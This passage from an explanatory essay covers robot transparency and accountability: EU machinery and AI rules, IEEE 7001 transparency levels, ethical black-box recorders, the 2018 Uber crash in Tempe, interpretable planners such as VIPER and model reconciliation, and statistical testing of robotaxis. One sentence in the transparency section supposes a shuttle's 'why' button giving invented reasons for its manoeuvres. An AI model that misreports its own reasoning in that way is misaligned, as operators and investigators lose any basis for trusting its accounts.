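| Factory robot with an AI safety system | No | Machinery Regulation from January 2027, with further AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| Driverless shuttle on public roads | No | Vehicle-approval law, for which future rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account |
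| Surgical robot that needs outside approval | Yes, from August 2028 | Medical-device law |
| Patrol robot that identifies people by their faces | Yes, from December 2027, for the identification system | GDPR, and the Machinery Regulation for its movements |

Article 14 also requires stricter supervision of the patrol robot, whose owner generally may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

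### Grading transparency

Engineers who want to comply with words like "sufficiently transparent" need something they can test. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, attempts to provide it. It defines transparency as passing on honest information that is relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that the recipient can understand. It then sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders and the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert advisers. The scale for users runs roughly as follows:

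| Level | What users receive |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible documents with general principles and example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training in which they can rehearse with the system |
| 3 | A brief, immediate answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A brief, immediate answer to "What would you do if this happened?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to their needs and situation |

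Suppose the shuttle company gives its remote operators a manual, a simulator and a button that explains the last manoeuvre, but the software cannot answer hypothetical questions. The shuttle would reach level 3 for its operators. That score would not cover pedestrians or investigators, so the company would have to assess separately what it offers people on the street and what it records for investigators. A single label such as "transparent" would hide these differences.

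The standard does not require every robot to reach the highest level on every scale, and trying to do so would be a mistake for some users. Young and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with their robot guide dog when it spoke less often, and a shuttle operator watching a dozen vehicles could not listen to twelve continuous explanations. A level also describes only the kind of information people can obtain, and does not measure how often that information is correct. The company would breach the standard's definition of transparency if its "why" button gave invented reasons, but somebody would have to compare the answers with the software's behaviour to detect the breach.

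### Recorders

Alan Winfield, who chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, had already argued in 2017, with Marina Jirotka, that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record what the robot sensed and the relevant parts of its internal state. They thought investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore to establish responsibility.

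A later paper by Winfield and colleagues on robot accident investigation gives the example of a neighbour who finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while the robot that should have called for help wanders around her home. Witnesses can describe the scene, but only a record could show whether the robot failed to detect the fall, detected it and decided not to call, or tried to call and lost its connection. The maker of the sensor, the developer of the software and the telephone company would each have a strong interest in the answer.

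A designer cannot record everything. Eight high-definition cameras taking ten pictures a second would produce about 1.8 terabytes of uncompressed images an hour. A list of 100 detected objects, at 100 bytes each and updated ten times a second, would take only 0.36 gigabytes. The list is far easier to keep and read, but it contains only what the perception software reported. An investigator also needs some of the images to discover that a "pedestrian" was really a wet patch of asphalt.

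The record must also be hard to falsify. A recorder can add to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code, so altering one entry invalidates all the later codes. If somebody outside the company holds a copy of the latest code, the company cannot rewrite the record without being detected. The codes can show that nobody changed the entries afterwards, but not that the entries were complete or accurate when they were recorded.

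The European Union's Machinery Regulation will require machinery to collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not, and to keep logs of these interventions and of safety software versions for five years. Autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour will also have to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year.

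These records serve a narrower purpose than the ethical black box. Manufacturers must keep them solely to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. An injured worker has no right under this provision to see them, and the decision data may be gone if an investigation starts late. But under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

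Ordinary crash recorders in cars are even less useful for questions of responsibility. The rules published on EUR-Lex for event data recorders in cars and light vans exclude information about the driver, the location, and the date and time of the event. The rules protect privacy and help researchers study how crashes unfold, but they were not written to establish why an automated driver chose a lane.

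### The crash in Tempe

A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows what investigators can do with a much fuller record. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving software was travelling at 45 miles an hour with one operator on board. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the software's data, video from inside and outside the car, and the operator's phone records.

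From these the investigators could reconstruct how the software had labelled Herzberg, moment by moment:

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted again that it would stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted by turns that it would stay still or continue along the next lane |
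| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still, then that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around a stationary object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised a collision course, too late to steer around her |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator began to steer, which switched the software off |

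The car first detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away, so its sensors had worked. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the wrong label did not have to be fatal, because a car should also avoid a bicycle or an unknown object.

The more damaging fault occurred whenever the label changed. According to *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the system reset its tracking each time. Software needs at least two of an object's positions to calculate its speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves more than four metres in three seconds, which is easy to measure. But with every new label, the software discarded the earlier positions, so a woman walking steadily across the road appeared to be a series of new, stationary objects.

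The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but its design prevented it from braking hard. Uber's developers had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. They had also decided that the car should not brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The operator was supposed to intervene. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it.

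An explanation on a screen would not have helped an operator who was looking elsewhere, and an alert with a fifth of a second left came too late for anyone to act on. The NTSB concluded that an operator who was watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Whether explanations help supervisors who are paying attention is a separate question, to be answered by experiments.

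### How much was explanation and how much was logging

Investigators could establish this sequence from logs of the labels, predictions and plans that the car's perception software produced during normal operation. They did not need an explainable AI method. Without the logs, they would have known only that the car hit a woman on a lit road and did not brake, and they could easily have blamed the darkness or a failed sensor.

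But the log recorded only that the labels changed. Somebody had to know that a new label erased the tracking history, and that the one-second delay was deliberate, to understand why that mattered. The investigators' explanation therefore combined recorded events with rules that Uber's engineers had written. It was also contrastive in places. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests that the fault could be fixed, though the evidence came from the company under investigation.

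Much of the case concerned company decisions that no robot could have recorded. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, it had cut the crew of each test car from two to one. The NTSB found that the company could have reviewed videos of its operators at work but rarely did, and that it had not adequately recognised how people's attention fades when they supervise automation. Even a perfect account of the software's reasoning might have made the crash look like a purely technical fault.

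The explanation also did not settle who should answer for the death. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal blame. Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Critics of human oversight warn that, under laws like Article 14, a company can appoint a supervisor to a task that people are known to perform badly, and the supervisor then bears the blame when something goes wrong.

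Some lawyers would go further and separate responsibility from explanation. If a manufacturer must pay for any harm caused by a defective robot, even when the manufacturer was not careless, the victim can be compensated without learning how the software made its decision. However, she still has to show that the product was defective, and compensating her does not help a regulator decide whether to take the rest of the fleet off the road. In Tempe, the fault in the tracking software could have endangered anyone the car relabelled several times.

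The balance between logging and explanation also depends on how a robot works. Uber's software left a record of labels and predictions because separate programs exchanged them. A vision-language-action model might leave only the images, the instruction and the motor commands. Investigators could see from these that the robot had struck someone, but not whether it had mistaken her for an object, misjudged her speed or ignored her. Unless the developers had built the robot to produce steps that people could read, investigators would need a post-hoc method to reconstruct the missing steps, and the reconstruction might be wrong.

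## The view that robots should be interpretable by design

Some researchers think that where a robot's mistake could do serious harm, developers should build it from models that people can read, so that nobody has to reconstruct its reasons. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her examples come mostly from courts, medicine and power grids, and they apply only partly to a machine that sees through cameras and moves.

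### Why an explanation can't replace a readable model

Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations that imitate the black box with a simpler model. If the simpler model always matched the black box, the developer could use it instead. But if it matches only, say, 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user can't tell which, so she has no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

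Even an explanation that closely matches a system's predictions may not describe how the system makes them. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. An engineer could make the same mistake with the driverless shuttle. A model that predicts the shuttle's braking from rainfall might nearly always be right, even if the shuttle's software has no information about rain, because rain leaves the wet patches that set off the brakes.

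The argument works against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against an explanation of one decision. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but the dozen tests that led to one action explain that action exactly. Rudin accepts this herself, noting that a logical model can be large while each of its explanations is small. An imperfect explanation can also give an engineer a hypothesis to test by experiment. The people who most need a readable model are those who must rely on an explanation without testing it, such as operators who have no time to do so.

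### Whether readable models perform worse

Few people would want interpretable robots if they had more accidents. DARPA assumed a trade-off between performance and explainability in its programme. Its chart placed deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, with decision trees at the opposite end. Rudin points out that the chart had no units and was not generated from data. Turek labels it "notional" in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later set of DARPA slides. The agency did not regard the trade-off as fixed, since one of its three strategies was to develop better interpretable models.

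Rudin's main counterexample is a list of three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, is about equally accurate on the same data.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

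error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the amount of error on the training data that the developer will accept to remove one rule. Suppose λ is 0.01, a three-rule list is wrong 34% of the time and a ten-rule list 31%. The short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41, so the algorithm chooses the short one. The developer has given up three points of accuracy on the training data, though the short list may do just as well on new cases.

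Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

These examples all involve structured data, in which each number already means something, such as a person's age. A robot's planner often receives data of this kind, such as a list of detected objects, but the camera supplies only pixels. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy, though she accepts that readable models often take more computing and expertise to build. Her evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt the trade-off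 in planning, but much less in perception.

### Behaviour trees and symbolic plans

Robot developers have long used readable planners. One is the *behaviour tree*, which came from video games and arranges a robot's checks and actions in branches. The software runs through the tree many times a second, and each check or action returns "succeeded", "failed" or "not yet finished". A "sequence" runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one fails. A "fallback" tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

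To fetch a cup, for example, a robot might follow a sequence: find the cup, grasp it, carry it and hand it over. The grasping step could be a fallback that tries the side of the cup, then the rim, then asks for help. If the robot asks for help, an engineer knows that both grasps failed. Writing such trees by hand is slow, and *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) cites several systems in which language models write or extend them.

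A behaviour tree sets out in advance what the robot will try, whereas a *symbolic planner* works out a new sequence of actions for each goal. Developers describe every action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards. The planner then searches for the most efficient sequence that leads from the current situation to the goal. Anyone who asks why the robot opened a cupboard can follow the plan and see that the cup was inside and that grasping it required an open door.

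### Training a tree to imitate a neural network

Behaviour trees and symbolic planners depend on knowledge that people write down, but it is hard to write down how to balance a pole on a moving cart. A neural network can learn to do this by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns such a network into a decision tree. The tree then controls the machine in place of the network, rather than serving as a post-hoc explanation of it.

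VIPER lets the trained network control the system and records each situation along with the action the network chose. It then trains a tree to predict those actions. The tree's small mistakes will lead to situations that the network never reached, such as a pole leaning unusually far. VIPER therefore lets the tree take control, records the situations that result, and labels each one with the action the network would have taken. It adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new tree, repeats the process many times, and keeps the tree that performs best.

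Some mistakes matter much more than others, so VIPER also weights the examples. The network comes with an estimate of the total future reward from each action. A situation's weight is the expected reward from following the network minus the expected reward from the worst available action. In an example with invented numbers, when the pole is nearly upright, following the network is worth 198 points and the worst action is worth 196, so the weight is 2. When the pole is about to fall, the values are 190 and 10, so the weight is 180. VIPER would draw the second situation 90 times as often when training the next tree, which can then use its few branches for decisions that matter.

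A toy tree for a small delivery robot shows why engineers want this form:

1. Is the nearest obstacle less than 1 metre away? If so, stop. If not, go to question 2.
2. Is it less than 3 metres away? If so, drive at 0.5 metres a second. If not, drive at 1.5 metres a second.

Suppose the robot consults the tree ten times a second and can slow down by 1 metre a second every second. At full speed, it may travel 15 centimetres past the 3-metre mark before it reacts, and it needs another metre to reach the lower speed. At that speed, it may travel 5 centimetres past the 1-metre mark before it reacts, and it needs about 13 more to stop. It will therefore stop at least 80 centimetres from any stationary obstacle that it first detects more than 3 metres away. This calculation proves the result for every such case, which no number of test drives could do. The proof does not cover a child who runs into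 the robot's path or an obstacle that its sensors miss.

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on simulated control problems and on Pong, the video game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps |
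| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The player never misses the ball |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five game situations can change before the action does |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The first three scores are the maximum possible, so those trees lost nothing in performance. The running controller lost about 4%.

In simplified Pong, a program that searches for exceptions to logical formulas found a flaw in a decision tree that imitated a neural network. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, ran the program again and proved that no exceptions remained. The original network did not have this flaw, so imitation can introduce faults as well as make them visible. But the researchers had no way to tell whether the network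 had other flaws.

Checking a tree was also much faster than checking a neural network. On Atari Pong, it took less than three seconds for each situation. A leading tool for checking networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. These tools have improved since 2018, so the difference is probably smaller now. The proofs depend on a model of the world, and for the pole, the researchers used simplified equations that hold only while it is nearly upright.

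### Plans that take the observer into account

A plan can puzzle people even when every step is readable. A robot can reduce this confusion by behaving as people expect. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) proposes scoring plans on two qualities. A plan is *explicable* if an observer can connect each action with a task, and *predictable* if the observer can tell from the tasks so far which will come next.

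The plan a person expects may be slow or even impossible for the robot. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) suggest that the robot should then keep its own plan and correct the person's picture of the situation, which they call *model reconciliation*. The robot compares its planning model with the person's and reports only the differences that make its plan look sensible.

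They illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which can topple over if it drives with its arm outstretched:

| | Robot's model | Person's model |
|---|---|---|
| What driving requires | Arm tucked in and torso lowered | Nothing special |
| What tucking the arm does | Tucks the arm and lowers the torso | Tucks the arm |

To move a block, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down. Tucking the arm looks unnecessary to the person. The algorithm starts from her model of the robot and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Here the robot only needs to tell her that driving requires a tucked arm, and it can leave out its torso.

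An explanation this short can stop working if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it. She will then expect an extra step and find the plan puzzling again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer explanation that remains valid whatever else she learns. In this case, it consists of both facts about the torso.

In simulated block-stacking tests where the models differed in ten ways, the shortest explanations contained only two or three of those differences. However, finding these explanations can be slow. In one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

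In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea with 27 people who supervised a simulated search-and-rescue robot. A disaster had blocked some routes and opened others, so the supervisors' maps were out of date. They had to judge whether the robot had chosen the best available route, and could ask it to correct their maps. Most of those who asked judged the route correctly. The study doesn't show how well they would have judged without the corrections.

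The study also found that the robot's own best plans had a lower average cost than the plans people expected (5.5 units against 16), but needed two or three corrections to the map. Even when the robot followed the expected plan, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

Model reconciliation requires the robot to know what the person believes. The 2017 paper assumes this knowledge, which is plausible for a supervisor with a known map but not for a stranger in a hotel corridor. The shortest explanation may not be the most useful, because several can be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value them differently. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user directs the explanation by adding a constraint to the planning problem and comparing the results.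 If she asks why Fetch tucks its arm instead of skipping that step, the planner removes the action and finds that no plan works.

### How readable robots compare with black boxes

Recent systems often put a readable layer on top of neural networks. In ConceptTree, which Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, tested on recordings of real kitchen tasks, a network looks at the camera image and scores statements such as "bread inside microwave" from 0 to 1. A decision tree at most seven levels deep uses these scores to choose the robot's next skill, such as closing the microwave. The table shows how much of each task the tree and a black-box vision-language model got through, on average, before choosing a wrong skill:

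| Task | Black box | ConceptTree |
|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 68% | 85% |
| Preparing iced cola and storing the milk | 20% | 95% |
| Brewing coffee | 5% | 37% |

The comparison gives the tree an advantage, because Wen and colleagues trained it on experts' choices in these tasks, whereas the black box worked from a description of the task. The scores also measure only the choice of skills, not whether the arm carried them out.

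*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar advantage in two household simulators. A vision-language model picked out the facts relevant to a task and wrote them as a symbolic planning problem, which a search-based planner solved. This method succeeded in 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in the other, far more than when models acted directly on what they saw. Small models with the planner were more reliable than much larger models without it.

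Other robots run programs that a language model writes. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveys both these programs and vision-language-action models, and classes the programs as readable and editable, unlike the models' weights. *CaP-X* (2026) compared 12 models at writing such programs. The models succeeded less often as the researchers removed ready-made building blocks that people had supplied. An improved system came close to human reliability on several tasks, in simulation and on real robots. Readable programs can therefore work well, but part of their success comes from engineers deciding in advance which steps are useful.

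Recent results give little sign that readable planning reduces performance, and they suggest that it may help with long tasks. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe vision-language-action models as capable of short skills but brittle in long procedures. They add a readable graph of the steps and leave the movements to the neural model.

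A robot can have a clear plan and still fail because it carries out the steps poorly. *Behavior-Skill* (2026) tested two leading vision-language-action models on the separate skills that make up 50 long household tasks, and they completed only 48.4% and 42.5% of those skills. If a plan needs five skills in a row and each succeeds independently 48.4% of the time, the robot will complete the plan less than 3% of the time.

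The evidence on readable movement control is more mixed and comes mainly from simple simulations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that evolves short control formulas, which did as well as or better than the alternatives, including a neural network. But according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree that imitates a pole-balancing network doesn't hold the pole as steadily as the network does. The tree can apply only a limited set of forces, so it keeps pushing the cart back and forth. On a real robot, this could wear out the motors or shake its load.

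### Where readability runs out

A tree can also become too large to read. At 50 nodes to a page, VIPER's tree for the simulated runner would fill 195 pages. An engineer could still trace any one decision, perhaps through 13 tests if the tree were balanced, but could not understand the tree as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's larger trees because people can't work through them for themselves. Smaller trees are sometimes possible. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best balance between size and performance, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and measures the effect of each cut.

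Interpretable rules are harder to build from camera images. A 640 by 480 pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, and a rule about the redness of one pixel means nothing to a person. VIPER's tree for Atari Pong avoided the problem by using seven numbers, such as the position of the ball, instead of the image. ConceptTree relies on a neural network to turn the image into statements. CW-Net likewise places a readable layer inside a neural planner.

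In one of ConceptTree's mistakes, the bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The tree showed that this happened because the score for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the threshold of 0.578. When Wen and colleagues changed that score to 1, the tree selected the correct action. The tree faithfully explains its choice and identifies the part that needs repair, but it doesn't show why the network scored the bread so low. The driverless shuttle could have the same problem. "Stop if there is a pedestrian ahead" is a readable rule, but it doesn't explain why the perception software mistook wet asphalt for a pedestrian.

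Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes systems. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make companies that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. The weaker rule would suit robots better, because so few studies compare an interpretable system and a trained black box on the same physical task. Under this rule, a factory considering humanoids like those at Mercedes would learn the success rates of both the humanoids and a behaviour tree with conventional vision software at sorting the same brackets.

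## The view that testing matters more than explanation

A factory with those success rates might decide it needed nothing more, and sceptics of explainable AI would call that sensible. They would judge a robot as regulators judge a drug, by whether it works in trials, and would fund more trials before funding explanations.

### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London set out this argument for medical AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They accept both drugs because they work. Plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were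 wrong.

London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is simpler can lead to deaths. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice".

Advocates of readable models often cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra care was saving them. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London argues instead that the network was right about who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed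 care, which nobody had tested. He would have regulators approve an AI system only for tasks on which someone has tested it, and keep checking it afterwards. Under that rule, a delivery robot that had passed trials only on dry pavements in daylight could not be used on wet nights until it had passed trials in those conditions too.

Maya Krishnan makes a more philosophical objection in *Against Interpretability* (2020), which challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has a "black box problem" at all. According to Pedeferri's summary, also called *Against Interpretability* (2021), she thinks people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as making AI ethical and trustworthy, and that there may be other ways to reach them. For example, someone who worries that a shuttle overlooks wheelchair users can measure how often it detects them. Krishnan also distinguishes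 the causes of a decision from a justification for it. Describing which of a person's neurons fired would not give her reasons for a decision, and a trace through a neural network may likewise fail to justify the network's decision.

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called current explanation methods a "false hope" and preferred rigorous validation. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not that they help with an individual case, because users too often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and fall back on intuition.

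Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI, reply that this objection applies mostly to images. If a method highlights the kidney in a scan, nobody knows whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. A highlighted blood glucose level has a clear meaning, and a doctor can judge whether it should matter. A robot's camera image is like the scan and its planner's list of objects is like the glucose level, so the sceptics have a stronger case against explanations of perception than of planning. Their case is stronger still against explanations of a vision-language-action model, which may never produce a list of objects.

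### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot drops a part in some fraction p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n attempts without a drop is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 attempts, that chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.003.

If a robot's true failure rate were above 0.3%, it would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. After such a run, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. This limit is always close to 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials, so they call this the *rule of three*.

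A failure rate of up to 0.3% may be acceptable for a robot that picks up metal brackets, although one that handles 10,000 a day could drop 30 of them daily. It is far too high for deaths. To show that a household robot kills someone less than once in ten million tasks, its maker would need about 30 million tasks without a death. One robot doing a task every minute, day and night, would take 57 years. A thousand robots could finish in three weeks, but testing them in people's homes would expose the public to the risk before the trial had measured it.

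Showing through testing that driverless cars are safe is just as hard. American drivers have somewhat more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below one per 100 million. If it had one fatal crash, it would need about 474 million.

Testing exposes a bad system much faster than explanation does. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had only six of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also found dangerous situations that nobody had known about,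 something that explaining a known failure can't do.

The rule of three depends on two assumptions that robot trials easily break. The first is that the trials are independent. If a robot completes ten tests in each of 100 kitchens without failing, but its failures depend only on the kitchen, the 1,000 tests count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%.

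The other is that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose the driverless shuttle brakes without cause on 2% of wet stretches of road and never on dry ones. In a city where 1% of stretches are wet, it has an 82% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a fault. If the company then moves it to a city where half the stretches are wet, its failure rate rises to 1%, more than three times the limit that the tests seemed to guarantee. That limit was correct for the first city but does not apply to the second. A software update raises the same problem because, strictly speaking, the trials tested a different system.

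### Robotaxis as the test case

Robotaxis have now driven far enough in public for this kind of evidence to be informative. In September 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced results for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver in five American urban areas up to the end of June. Waymo compared its cars' crashes with those that police recorded among human drivers in the same areas. It adjusted the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and, for injury crashes as a whole, for the 32% that never reach police records.

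| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, with the human rate taken as exact. The interval for serious crashes is the widest because it is based on only three crashes, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

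The improvement varied widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end collisions were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169, and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. These include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car that had stopped unexpectedly, like the collision behind the shuttle, but not crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anyone.

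Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but an outside body reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

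This study covered about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, or only about 64 Waymo crashes at the reported rate. The results for individual cities are much less certain. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it concerns injury crashes over a longer period. Both San Francisco figures could be correct, though readers who saw only one would get a very different impression of the cars than readers who saw only the other.

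Insurance claims provide a way to check safety without relying on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

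A passenger choosing between a Waymo car and an average human driver on the same streets has good evidence for choosing the Waymo car, and nobody had to explain why the car made any particular turn to produce it. This evidence is much better than a convincing message on the cabin screen.

The evidence has limits. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers. Its results exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The results also combine many software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. Remote staff sometimes help the cars, so the results don't measure the software alone. Waymo also says it has not yet driven far enough to compare death rates statistically.

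Few robots have a record like this. TechSpot notes that American companies must report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage. Waymo publishes both, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that doesn't publish its mileage. Relying on testing, as the sceptics propose, therefore requires a good deal of transparency about test results and miles driven, though not about the reasons for a robot's decisions.

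### What a crash rate leaves out

Defenders of explanation can accept every number in Waymo's table and still object that a rate doesn't identify the cause of a failure. If the shuttle had an equally good record, the collision behind it would be counted as one more rear-end crash. The engineer would not learn from that count that wet asphalt sets off the brakes, or whether ten other collisions had the same cause.

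A rate is also a poor guide to settings where nobody has measured it. In 2026, TechSpot reported that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Results for city streets could not have revealed this problem, however many miles they covered. Knowing the cause of a fault can help in such settings. For example, an engineer who has traced the shuttle's needless braking to wet asphalt can predict trouble in the rainier city before passenger service starts there.

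Sceptics would answer that the company should test the shuttle in the rain before moving it to another city. But somebody has to think of rain, out of all the ways in which the two cities differ, and an explanation of how the software works can help them do so. Cinà and colleagues similarly argue that explanations can help researchers discard an implausible model before trying it on patients, and can suggest which differences between the groups in a clinical trial to check. Trials are also slow and expensive, often leave out the sort of people doctors treat, and go out of date.

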